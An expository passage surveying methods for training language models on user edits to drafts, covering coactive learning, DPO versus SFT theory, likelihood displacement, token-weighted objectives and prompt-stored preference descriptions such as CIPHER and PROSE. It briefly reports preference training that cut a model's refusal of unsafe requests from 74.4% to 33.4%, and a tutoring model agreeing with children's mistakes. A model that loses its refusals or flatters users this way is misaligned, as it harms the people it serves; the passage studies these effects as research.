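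The researchers simulated the user with an "expert" model that they had trained on human preferences for the same task, and they treated its implicit reward as the true objective. In one version, the expert wrote five complete responses, and the simulator returned the worst one that still beat the draft. The other version was closer to editing, because the expert kept most of the draft and rewrote only the last 5 or 10 tokens of a summary or the last 10 or 20 of an answer. Rewards rose in every case, even when the expert changed only five tokens.

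The researchers then asked GPT-4 to choose between responses from the trained model and from the base model. These are the shares that the trained model won:

| Task | Trained on improved responses | The same, with some wrong pairs | Trained on comparisons of its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 7B | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Answers, 13B | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

Models trained on coactive feedback had higher win rates than those trained on ordinary comparisons, even though the comparisons contained no errors. But GPT-4 judged responses to only 100 prompts, so the gap of about four points for answers could be due to chance. The "improved responses" here were the complete new ones. Tucker and colleagues did not report win rates for models trained on partial rewrites, which most resemble real edits.

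The wrong pairs arose when none of the expert's five responses beat the draft. The simulator still returned the best of the five, so the pair trained the model toward a worse text. This happened more often as the model improved, until more than 35% of summary pairs and more than 45% of answer pairs were wrong, but the win rates hardly changed.

These errors were probably mild, so the result is weaker evidence of tolerance for error than it seems. They occurred mostly when the draft was already good, and the simulator still chose the best alternative it had. In a smaller test with film reviews, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into up to about 40% of pairs, and the model still learned. There too, the simulator usually picked the best of the responses that were worse than the draft. A wrong pair's effect on the regret bound depends on its slack, which is how much worse the revision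 is than the draft, so many near ties can do less harm than a few bad edits. Neither test covers users who make large mistakes or keep making the same one.

The researchers also varied α from 0.1 to 1 on the film reviews. The model improved at every level and learned faster from better feedback.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for personal assistants. The summary model was trained on about 80,000 pairs, and someone who edits ten drafts a day would need more than twenty years to produce that many. Tucker and colleagues suggest CoRLL for personalization, but at this scale their results are more relevant to pooling edits from many users. Those users would disagree with one another, whereas the expert had a single, fixed objective.

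Evidence from real users is less clear. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback, such as requests for clarification, in two large collections of chats. Training on the content of the feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. These users were writing messages rather than editing drafts, so the result doesn't directly apply to edits. It does show that feedback from real conversations can be less useful than a simulation would suggest.

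### Features and planning

Jain's robot learned a task from about five corrections, while the summary model took tens of thousands of pairs. The tasks differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the features. Engineers had given the robot a short description of what might matter, so a correction only had to adjust the weights on those features.

That description took a lot of work to write. Jain and colleagues used 75 numbers to describe the shape of the path, the tilt of the object and its distance from nearby surfaces. They added features for pairs of object properties so that the robot could learn, for example, to keep liquids away from electronics. When the robot used only one group of features, its score fell from 0.89 to between 0.75 and 0.86, still better than the hand-coded rules.

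A program can count the words in a text, but it needs another model to judge directness, and "sounds like me" has no obvious measure. A designer can choose a few features for the system to learn about, which makes learning fast but fails when users care about something else. Using the whole language model instead requires much more data.

A second difference is that the proofs assume the system always presents its highest-scoring output. A language model can't search every possible text, so it samples. Suppose the email assistant already scores "Please send the report" above the roundabout version, but happens to write the roundabout one. The user corrects it, and the perceptron raises the weight on directness again, although the weights already ranked this pair correctly. A run of such drafts could raise the weight too high.

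Tucker and colleagues reply that such a pair is merely uninformative, and DPO does make smaller updates for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In their film review test, choosing the best of three drafts worked better than taking the first, but choosing from nine added little more. They used the first draft in the two main tests to save computing power. Robots have a milder form of the problem, since Jain's robot also chose among sampled paths.

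### Timing and effort

A person who pushes a robot arm can feel the result at once, and pushes again if it isn't enough. An email user may not see the effect of an edit until the next day, in a message to someone else. If one update is too large, the user may not have a chance to correct it soon, and may never connect the odd new draft with the old edit.

The rule doesn't require live contact, however. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), users looked at paths in a simulator before the robot carried them out, because the first plans could be far from acceptable. The study covered 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks, and on the PR2 household robot people corrected waypoints by dragging them on a screen. Checking a path before the robot moves resembles reviewing a draft before sending it. But users could repeat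 a task several times in a few minutes, which people rarely do with an email. A writing assistant could get closer to that repetition by redrafting the rest of a document after each edit.

A push on a robot also has a time and a force, while an edit record contains only the text before and after editing. It leaves out the user's hesitations and any wording they tried and then deleted. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and gaze while 59 people read answers from language models. A reward model predicted preferences with 55% accuracy from the text alone, and 64% when these signals were added. The participants were reading, not editing, but similar recordings might help explain an edit.

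Pushes and edits also differ in how effort relates to the size of the change. When a person pushes a robot, a larger change takes more effort. When a user edits text, the number of keystrokes is a poor measure of both the effort and the size of the change. A user can delete a whole paragraph with one key, spend five minutes on the tone of a single sentence, or reverse a sentence's meaning by adding "not".

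This matters less for the update than one might expect, because the penalty for effort dropped out of the robot's rule, and a text version would not need to count keystrokes either. Effort matters more for interpreting what the user leaves unchanged, since someone may keep a weak paragraph because fixing it would take too long. If features are summed over the text, that paragraph contributes equally to the original and edited versions and cancels out, so the perceptron update neither rewards nor penalizes it.

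### How far should a local change spread?

The robot has to spread a push along the path because the person applies force at only one point. A user who edits a text returns a complete version, so the system doesn't have to infer the rest. Learning from edits is therefore closer to the original preference perceptron than to the robot's version of it.

A user who edits a text may not make every change it needs. If they change only "Dear Dr Smith" to "Hi Anna", "Yours sincerely" at the bottom is probably now wrong too. The closing is at the other end of the email, while the sentence right after the greeting may need no change, so smoothing the edit over neighbouring words would spread it to the wrong places. Formality connects the greeting and the closing, so a learner with a feature for formality could carry the change to the closing of the next email, while a learner without one might only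 pick up the new greeting.

The simulated edits in the CoRLL tests avoided this difficulty because the expert always rewrote the end of the draft, so no old text came after the new words. If a person changes only the first line of a page, the rest of the page stays the same, and DPO compares how probable that text is after each of the two openings. The text will often fit the old opening better because the model wrote it to follow that opening.

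### The edits a user did not make

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a way to learn more from an edit. It describes any human action by the options the person had and the behaviour each option stands for. A push, for instance, stands for the path it would produce. Coactive learning uses only the draft and the revision, so it misses the evidence in the options the user decided against.

Take the user who replaces "Please do not hesitate to contact me" with "Call me". One explanation is that the user wants short emails, and another is that the user wants a friendly closing. Suppose the rewards under each explanation are as follows:

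| Option | Reward if the user wants brevity | Reward if the user wants a friendly closing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | 0 | 0 |
| Write "Call me" | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the line | 3 | 0 |

If the user could only keep the draft or write "Call me", the noisily rational model with a rationality coefficient of 1 gives the edit a probability of 88% whether the user wants brevity or a friendly closing. The edit is then not evidence for either explanation over the other. Adding deletion as a third option changes the probability to 26% if the user wants brevity and 79% if the user wants a friendly closing. The edit then favours the friendly closing by three to one, because someone who only wanted brevity would probably have deleted the line.

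The answer depends on which edits the user considered, and nobody recorded those. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* warns that a wrong guess about these options can make the inference worse. If the user never considered deleting the line, keeping it is not evidence about brevity, and the three-to-one preference is unfounded. Users can write almost anything but consider very little of it, so the set of all possible texts is also a poor model of their options. A language model could suggest alternatives, but the edits it rates as likely may not be the ones the user considered.

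Users also choose whether to edit at all. In the paper's terms, choosing between kinds of feedback is a meta-choice, as when a person switches a robot off instead of correcting it. A user who gets a poor draft can ask for a new one, explain the problem in words, or write the email from scratch. People who edit a draft have probably found most of it worth keeping, so a system that learns only from edits will have no record of its worst failures.

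## How is a language model trained on edits?

CoRLL uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats each edit as a preference for the revision over the draft. Misra and colleagues point out that the same edits can also be used for two other kinds of training, and they worked out when each of the three should work best.

One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the user's revision. The other ignores the wording of the revision and uses only the edit cost, or how much the user edited the draft. A second model learns to predict this cost from the context and the draft, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

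The methods differ most clearly on empty edits, where the user keeps the draft unchanged. SFT trains the model to imitate the draft. The cost-based method assigns it a cost of zero, the best possible result. DPO learns nothing from it, because the two texts in the pair are identical and their rewards always cancel.

### The balance equation

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues need a model of the user. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the user turns draft y into y′. The ideal model π* gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the model that wrote the drafts and c(x, y) is the average edit cost of text y. This is the formula behind DPO, with minus the edit cost as the reward. Their condition for edits to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which they call the balance equation, is

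q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Suppose the ideal model is three times as likely to write a plain version of an email as a formal one. For the equation to hold, the user must change the formal version into the plain one three times as often as the reverse, for example 30% of the time versus 10%. Rates of 3% and 1% would also work, so the equation can hold even if users rarely edit.

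A pair containing both versions can arise in two ways. If the starting model writes the formal version 80% of the time and the plain one 20%, then 0.8 × 30% = 24% of records show a change from formal to plain, and 0.2 × 10% = 2% show the reverse. The plain version wins 24 of every 26 such pairs, or 92%. In general,

P(y′ ≻ y | x) = π₀(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) / (π₀(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) + π₀(y′ | x) q(y | x, y′))

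Substituting the balance equation and the formula for π* makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

P(y′ ≻ y | x) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β)

This is the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, the starting model is four times as likely to produce the formal version as the plain one, and the ideal model is three times as likely to produce the plain version as the formal one. The difference in cost has to account for a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, and σ(log 12) is again 92%. The result justifies using DPO on edits, even though a person wrote one of the two texts.

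The equation is a strong assumption because it limits how one-sided editing can be. It fails for someone who always corrects a misspelt name and never misspells a correct one. The left side would then involve dividing by zero, while the right side is finite as long as the starting model sometimes makes the mistake. Many real edits go in only one direction, and for these the equation is at best an approximation.

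### When each method should work best

Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of reaching the best possible text in a single edit. γ is high for a thorough editor and low for someone who fixes one thing at a time.

Their theorem for SFT includes an error term that more data cannot remove. SFT trains the model to write like the revisions, and one round of editing closes only part of the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. This distance ranges from 0, when the two models are equally likely to write any given text, to 1, when they have no texts in common. After SFT on unlimited data, the remaining distance is at most (1 − γ) times the original. If the original distance is 0.5, the remaining distance is at most 0.1 when γ = 0.8, but at most 0.45 when γ = 0.1. SFT is the best choice when this remaining error is smaller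 than the error the developer will accept.

A developer can reduce the remaining error by collecting edits to the new model's drafts and training again. With γ = 0.1, ten rounds would reduce a distance of 0.5 to about 0.17 if the model learned perfectly in each round. In the analysis, each round needs about 23% more edits than the one before.

DPO has no such leftover error, and its bound doesn't depend on γ. A revision only has to be better than the draft, in the sense of the balance equation. But the data must cover the ways the candidate models differ. If no draft or revision contains a bulleted list, the pairs cannot show whether the user likes bulleted lists. The number of edits required also rises steeply if training is allowed to move the model far from its starting point.

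The theorem for the cost-based method doesn't use the balance equation, but it does require edit cost to follow a fairly simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features, which is close to the robot's situation. It also requires the starting model to write good texts reasonably often. If the ideal model wrote only texts that make up 1% of the starting model's output, the main term in the number of edits required would be 100 times as large as if the two models were the same.

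Misra and colleagues did not run the cost-based method. A cost model can be badly wrong about texts unlike those in its training data, and a language model trained to minimize its predictions may learn to write such texts. Their theorem covers a version of the method that avoids this by assigning each text the highest cost that any plausible cost model predicts for it. Finding that maximum is impractical for large neural networks.

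### Tests with thorough and light editors

The experiments covered email writing and summarization, with hidden user preferences that depended on the type of source article. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, simulated two users. One was thorough and fixed everything that conflicted with its preferences. The other, a light editor, acted on only a few of the preferences each time. The same ideal text would satisfy both. For each user, the researchers collected 20,000 edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails.

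Each trained model then wrote 200 drafts for the thorough user, whichever user had supplied its training data. The table shows the average edit cost as a share of the draft's length, which can exceed 1 if the user makes more changes than the draft has words.

| Method | Summaries, thorough editor's data | Summaries, light editor's data | Emails, thorough editor's data | Emails, light editor's data |
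|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for SFT fit the theory. Training on the thorough editor's data nearly halved the edit cost of summaries, while training on the light editor's data barely reduced it. DPO did equally well on emails with either editor's data, as its theorem suggests. But on summaries, DPO with the thorough editor's data did worse than no training, which the theory does not explain.

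The combined method adds the SFT objective, multiplied by a weight λ, to the DPO objective. It did far better than either method alone on summaries, but hardly better than no training on emails with the light editor's data. Misra and colleagues suspect that they chose λ badly. They picked the setting at which the model best predicted 200 held-out revisions. SFT optimises this kind of prediction, but doing well at it may be a poor guide to how much a user will edit.

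The pattern was much the same when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test. With the thorough editor's data, edit costs for summaries were 0.49 for SFT, 0.97 for DPO and 0.18 for the combination.

At the settings the researchers tried, DPO and the combined method also tended to produce models that repeated the same text until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers cut off outputs from every method once they had repeated themselves for 200 characters. The table therefore shows DPO's results with this fix, and a product without it would probably do worse.

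### Choosing a model by trial

A developer may not know in advance whether users edit thoroughly. Misra and colleagues therefore trained a model with SFT, one with DPO and one with the combination, then let a bandit algorithm decide which should write each draft. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose quality it has to discover by trying them. This one tries each model once, and from then on picks the model with the lowest value of

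average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the current round and N is how often that model has written a draft. The second term favours models with few trials. The researchers set α to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost.

Suppose one model averages 60 edited tokens over 40 drafts and another averages 150 over 4 drafts. In round 45 their scores are 14 and 4, so the algorithm tries the second model again because its score is lower, despite its worse average. If that average stays at 150, the scores in the next round are 14 and 19, and the algorithm returns to the first model.

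The bandit avoided the worst results on summaries, but it cannot be expected to beat its best candidate, and users have to fix the bad drafts it produces while exploring. For emails with the thorough editor's data, its cost of 0.42 was slightly higher than that of all three candidates. That must be partly chance, since each of its drafts came from one of those candidates. Across the four settings, the bandit's largest shortfall from the best result was 0.159 and the combined method's was 0.161, so the bandit's added complexity gained almost nothing by that measure.

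### How both texts can become less probable

DPO's objective depends only on the gap between the rewards of two texts, and the gap can widen while both texts become less probable. In this example β is 1, and the probabilities are much higher than those of real texts:

| | Draft | Revision | All other texts | DPO objective | DPO plus SFT (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
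| Good outcome | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| Bad outcome | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.86 | −0.18 | −2.48 |

In both outcomes, the revision's probability relative to the draft's has risen fivefold, so DPO scores them equally. But in the bad outcome, the model is half as likely to write the user's revision as it was before training. The SFT term scores this outcome lower than the other one, and lower than no training at all. This may be one reason the combined method did so well on summaries.

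Training can improve the objective while making the preferred texts less probable, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some of the probability shifted to "No" and "Never".

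Their explanation starts from how a language model picks the next word. The model scores each word by how well the word's vector matches the model's internal state, and a higher score makes the word more probable. DPO shifts the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number stands for how affirmative the word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it raises "Yes" more, because the subtraction cancels much of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

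The evidence is mixed on whether the problem is severe for edits. One reason to expect it to be is that an edited text usually shares most of its words with the draft. Pal and colleagues developed a method called Smaug after observing that DPO could lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Smaug adds a term to the objective that keeps probabilities high in such cases. Razin and colleagues, however, found that edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement, while a measure based on the model's internal states did. The measure is calculated by summing the states for each text, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred text's sum. Their test used two general collections of preference pairs, which may include few pairs as close as a draft and a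 light edit.

In pairs that scored high on this measure, the rejected text was often longer than the preferred one. Users who trim wordy drafts would produce many such pairs.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term also raised it, but by less. For edits, the SFT term looks more practical, since such a strict filter would discard nearly all of a user's data.

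### Separating kept words from changed ones

An edit record offers another remedy, because a program can compare the draft with the revision and find which words the user changed. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) applies this to edits by clinicians. Its method, SALT, first aligns the two texts. If the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the revision is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the alignment marks "patient" and "aspirin" as kept, "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed, and the rest of the revision as added.

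SALT trains the model to make kept and added words more probable, as SFT does. For each removed word, it adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so training does little to lower a word's probability further once the word is unlikely.

The edits came from doctors and scribes using software from Abridge, a company that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations. They were doing their normal work and had no instructions about how to edit. The small training set had 70 notes from seven physicians, divided into 1,279 short summaries. Users changed only about 6% of the tokens.

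With the language model T5, SALT brought new summaries slightly closer to the clinicians' revisions than SFT did. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 58.4 with SALT and 57.8 with SFT. Compared with SFT, SALT led the model to repeat about 5% fewer of the words that clinicians had removed. The model also used about 7% fewer of the words they had added, but 7% more of the medical concepts they had added.

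Training on the edits made the model worse at its original task, where overlap fell from 36.1 to 34.3 with SFT and to 34.8 with SALT. Yao and colleagues reversed this drop by mixing in older training examples and treating the reference summaries in those examples as edits to the model's output. Overlap then rose to 36.3 on the original task and to 60.4 on the clinicians' edits.

They also compared SALT with DPO, using the very small model GPT-2. DPO gave no more word overlap than SFT, and SALT gave slightly more than either. Training favoured the clinician's revision over the draft in 37% of cases with SFT, 48% to 53% with DPO and 59% with SALT. In most cases, therefore, SFT on the revisions raised the draft's likelihood at least as much as the revision's. SFT also rewards the words that the two texts share, which helps explain this result.

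Privacy rules make clinicians' edits hard to obtain, so *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate them. SALT again did better than DPO. It improved a measure of factual accuracy by 2.0% for Llama 2 7B and 4.6% for GPT-2, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for DPO. However, the imitation was rough. A doctor and two medical students checked ten samples and judged that only about 43% of GPT-4's instructions for improving a summary made it more factual. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work with user edits to clinical documentation.

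### Weighting words within DPO

More recent methods keep DPO but give some words more influence than others. Suppose a user changes "I will call you tomorrow" to "I will call you tonight". Ordinary DPO makes "tonight" more likely and "tomorrow" less likely. The first four words are the same in both versions, so they cancel, and DPO doesn't directly raise or lower their probabilities. Those probabilities can still shift as the model changes.

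*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights in the rejected text only. In its best setting, changed words there count double and shared words count half. In the example, "tomorrow" gets a weight of −2 and "tonight" a weight of +1. Each of the first four words counts fully in the preferred text and half in the rejected one, for a net weight of +0.5. The method therefore pushes the model somewhat toward the words the user kept, much as an SFT term would.

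Lai and colleagues wanted to stop a model that talks with autistic children from agreeing with the children's mistakes. They trained on 912 pairs written by language models and screened by an expert. With Qwen2.5 7B, a human expert found this fault absent from 57% of replies after SFT, 88% after DPO and 93% after the weighted version of DPO. Weighting had a larger effect on repetition. The rate of repeated four-word sequences was 1.0% after SFT, 4.1% after DPO and 0.3% with weighting.

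They traced the repetition partly to the end-of-text marker. After DPO, the model was less likely to stop where a reference reply stopped. Every draft also ends with that marker, so DPO penalises it along with the rest of the rejected text. This could also explain the endless repetition that Misra and colleagues saw, though they did not test for it.

Ignoring the shared words completely made the results worse. When Lai and colleagues stopped asking for minimal changes in the training pairs, every method, including ordinary DPO, scored 1 to 4 percentage points lower. A small difference between the two texts in a pair therefore helps by showing more clearly what to change, as long as the training method also protects the rest of the text.

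*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. People marked passages they disliked in answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and the model rewrote one passage at a time, so each pair of versions differed by one edit. Human judges rated the model trained on these pairs at 1634 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. Marking passages took annotators only 9% longer than comparing answers. But training on the one-edit pairs with plain DPO could make the model collapse, so the researchers used a variant designed for similar texts.

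One wrong word often forces several others to change with it, so counting every changed word equally is crude. *GAW-PO* (2026) tends to give the largest weights to the words where the rejected text first goes wrong, and small weights to the words that follow from the error. The same word can get a high weight where it is a mistake and a low one where it is correct. For extracting structured data from text, *PVminerLLM2* (2026) gives formatting a weight of zero. *PORT* (2026) recalculates the weights as the model changes, aiming to learn from noisy preferences as if they were clean.

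### Edits to an older model's drafts

Machine translation offers the largest supply of real edits, because professional translators routinely correct machine output, which is called post-editing. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) treated each corrected translation as preferable to the machine's version. They got the best results by using SFT on the corrected translations first and then training on the preferences. Combining the two objectives also worked well on summaries, but there they were added together instead of used one after the other.

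When a company replaces the model that wrote the drafts, translators' past corrections can also be closer to the old model's output than to the new one's. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 English passages that an older system had translated into Hindi and people had corrected. Turning the old system's output into the corrected version took an average of 0.43 edits per word, compared with 0.52 for the output of a much newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. The translators had fixed the old drafts rather than translating from scratch, so their versions kept much of the old system's wording.

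SFT on such records would teach the newer model to write more like its predecessor, even where the newer model's wording was better. Preference training has a related problem, because the rejected texts contain mistakes that the newer model may no longer make. A company with years of stored edits may therefore have fewer useful training examples than records.

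## Can the preference behind an edit be put into words?

Instead of training the model on edits, an assistant can keep a written record of what each edit suggests about the user. A language model reads the draft and the revision and writes a preference description, such as "informal with friends, no stock phrases". The assistant adds this description to its prompt the next time it writes for the same user. If a company later replaces the model, the same description can go into the new model's prompt.

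Gao and colleagues developed this approach in 2024 and named the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. They wanted to avoid fine-tuning a separate model for each user, which is expensive and may undo safety properties that a company tested before release. Misra and colleagues later fine-tuned models on similar tasks.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER keeps a history that pairs each past context with a description. It stores the context as a list of numbers from a small language model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. Each round has seven steps:

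1. The user supplies a context, such as notes for an email.
2. CIPHER finds the k most similar contexts in the history and retrieves their descriptions. The researchers tried k = 1 and k = 5.
3. If k is more than 1, the language model merges the descriptions into a short phrase that keeps the most common preferences.
4. The model writes a draft from the context and the description.
5. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
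6. CIPHER measures the edit cost.
7. If the cost is no higher than a threshold δ, CIPHER stores the description it has just used alongside the new context. If the cost is higher, the model compares the draft with the revision and infers a new description, which CIPHER stores instead.

The threshold is there because a model that has to explain a tiny edit tends to answer that the user has no preference, when a light edit more likely means that the description worked. CIPHER can therefore use even an empty edit, by extending the description to a new context. But if a user leaves a poor draft alone because they are in a hurry, CIPHER will extend a poor description in the same way.

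When the model infers a new description of a user's preference, its prompt contains the draft and the revision but not the description used to write the draft. Suppose CIPHER has already inferred that a user likes bullet points, and the user changes only the tone of a bulleted draft. The new description may then mention only the tone. Merging several retrieved descriptions can restore the preference for bullet points if enough of them mention it.

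### The simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with GPT-4 as the assistant. The documents came from five sources and the notes from four, and the user had a different hidden preference for each source. For example, the user wanted news summaries written as playful stories for young children, and Wikipedia summaries as brief bullet points. The assistant had to work out from the text which preference applied. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with equal numbers of texts from each source in mixed order.

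GPT-4 also simulated the user, in two stages. It first judged whether the draft suited the hidden preference, then revised the draft only if it didn't. The researchers added the first stage because GPT-4 always made changes when they simply asked it to revise, even if the draft was already satisfactory. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, saw the same tendency in GPT-4o when they left out the first stage.

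### Edit costs and accuracy

The table gives the total tokens edited over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. A description counts as accurate if an automatic similarity measure places it closer to the true preference for that source than to the preferences for the other sources. Guessing would be accurate 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

| Method | Edit cost, summaries | Accuracy, summaries | Edit cost, emails | Accuracy, emails |
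|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
| The same, but the model states a preference before writing | 40,747 | 23% | 24,292 | 30% |
| CIPHER, k = 1 | 33,926 | 52% | 10,781 | 44% |
| CIPHER, k = 5 | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
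| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

CIPHER's output needed the least editing among the methods that had to learn the preference. On summaries, it also used about 300,000 tokens, compared with 800,000 for putting past edits in the prompt. Using one description for every context did worse on summaries than learning nothing, since no single style suits both children's stories and bulleted notes.

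The results for emails are harder to explain. Only about 26% of the contexts that CIPHER retrieved for emails came from the right source, which is hardly better than chance, compared with 76% to 82% on summaries for the versions in the table. Something other than finding the right context must therefore account for much of the reduction in editing on emails. One possibility is the threshold step, which copies a description to a new context whenever that description leads to a light edit. A phrase that suits most emails could spread through the history this way.

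CIPHER's lowest edit cost on summaries was still five times the edit cost with the true preference. Most failures occurred when the model inferred a description from an edit. It often missed that the user wanted a brief text, or one that addressed the reader as "you". Merging descriptions made them more general, for example by reducing "second-person narrative" to "narrative". The prompts probably contributed, because they asked for a short phrase and only for preferences that are "widely used".

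Some descriptions also contained things the user had never wanted. For film reviews, the simulated user wanted direct, concise questions and answers, but in round 199 CIPHER's description was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity".

### Tests with people

Gao and colleagues ran two small human tests. In one, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's version to the one written from past edits. In the other, three people edited a mixture of drafts and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. In both tests the researchers told people which preference to apply, so the results don't show whether CIPHER can discover what a person wants.

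Gröner and Chiou came closer to testing that. They gave participants an audience, either children watching television or busy managers, and let them choose the style. The analysis included 30 people, who each revised up to ten summaries. The researchers compared an assistant that didn't learn with one that was given past edits and one that kept a running list of inferred preferences. The last was a simplified version of PRELUDE, without CIPHER's retrieval of similar contexts.

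When GPT-4o simulated the user, both learning methods needed only a single edit to beat the assistant that didn't learn. With people, showing past edits brought no significant improvement. The list of preferences brought a significant one, but only eight people were in that group, and they had mostly cut sentences without rewriting anything. Gröner and Chiou did not trust this result and concluded that neither method had shown a benefit with people.

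One inferred preference was that "the user shortened the summary significantly". This was true, but it left out how long a summary should be, and later summaries were no shorter. A useful description has to specify what the next text should be like, and a report of the last edit may not do that.

### Checking a description by writing with it

CIPHER can test a new description only when the user edits another draft. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tests it sooner, by having the model write a new version of the text from the description and compare it with what the user wrote. If the two differ, the model refines the description and tries again, up to three times. PREDICT then splits the description into components, such as "use emojis", and checks each against the user's other texts.

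For this check, a language model scores how well each text supports the component, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong confirmation. PREDICT drops the component if there are at least two texts and their average score is below 0.25. Suppose PREDICT infers "open with a question" and "mention the reader's flat" from an email to a friend. If the user's two other emails score +1 and 0 for the question, the average is 0.5 and the component stays. If both score 0 for the flat, PREDICT drops that component.

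The same team developed this into PROSE, described in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025). PROSE allows up to five rounds of refinement. Both methods learn from texts that the user writes without seeing a draft. The researchers chose this partly because a draft influences what the user writes.

They also found that edit cost was a poor guide to the quality of a description. When they gave assistants different parts of the true preference, the correlation between accuracy and edit cost was only −0.43. Two drafts written from the same preference could need very different amounts of editing.

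The next table shows how well the assistant's texts matched the true preferences, on a scale from −2 to +2. Each score is an average across summaries and emails and across four language models. GPT-4o simulated the user.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No description | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, k = 1 | 0.14 |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE without the check on components | 1.02 |
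| PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts in the prompt | 1.37 |
| PROSE and the user's past texts together | 1.49 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 1.83 |

Nearly two-thirds of PROSE's lead over CIPHER came from better prompts, and the check on components added only 0.05. According to Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the components the check removed had usually done little harm. Some matched what the model would have done anyway, and others were too specific to affect a different text.

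The check helped more in PREDICT's other test, where an agent crossed a grid and collected objects whose shapes or colours the user liked. The user also picked up objects they had no opinion about if these were on the shortest route, so a single example could be misleading. Checking against other examples closed 7.0% of the gap between knowing nothing and knowing the true preferences, compared with 1.6% for emails and 5.2% for summaries. This is another form of the robot's problem of unintended learning, and comparing several examples is a natural remedy.

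Such a check shows whether a pattern recurs, but recurrence doesn't prove that the user cares about the pattern. If someone dislikes stock phrases and their emails also happen to be short, "write short emails" will pass the check.

### Spoken corrections to a robot

Some robot systems also store written notes on corrections. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system for a robot arm that people correct by speaking. In one example, the robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and starts by picking up the scissors. The person tells it to open the drawer first. Later the gripper misses the handle, and the person says "move a little bit to the right".

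GPT-4 first classifies each correction as being about the plan or the movement. Once the person is satisfied with the result, GPT-4 extracts any information worth keeping from the exchange. From the correction about the drawer, it can keep the rule that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. From the correction to the movement, it keeps numbers, such as the gripper's position relative to the handle.

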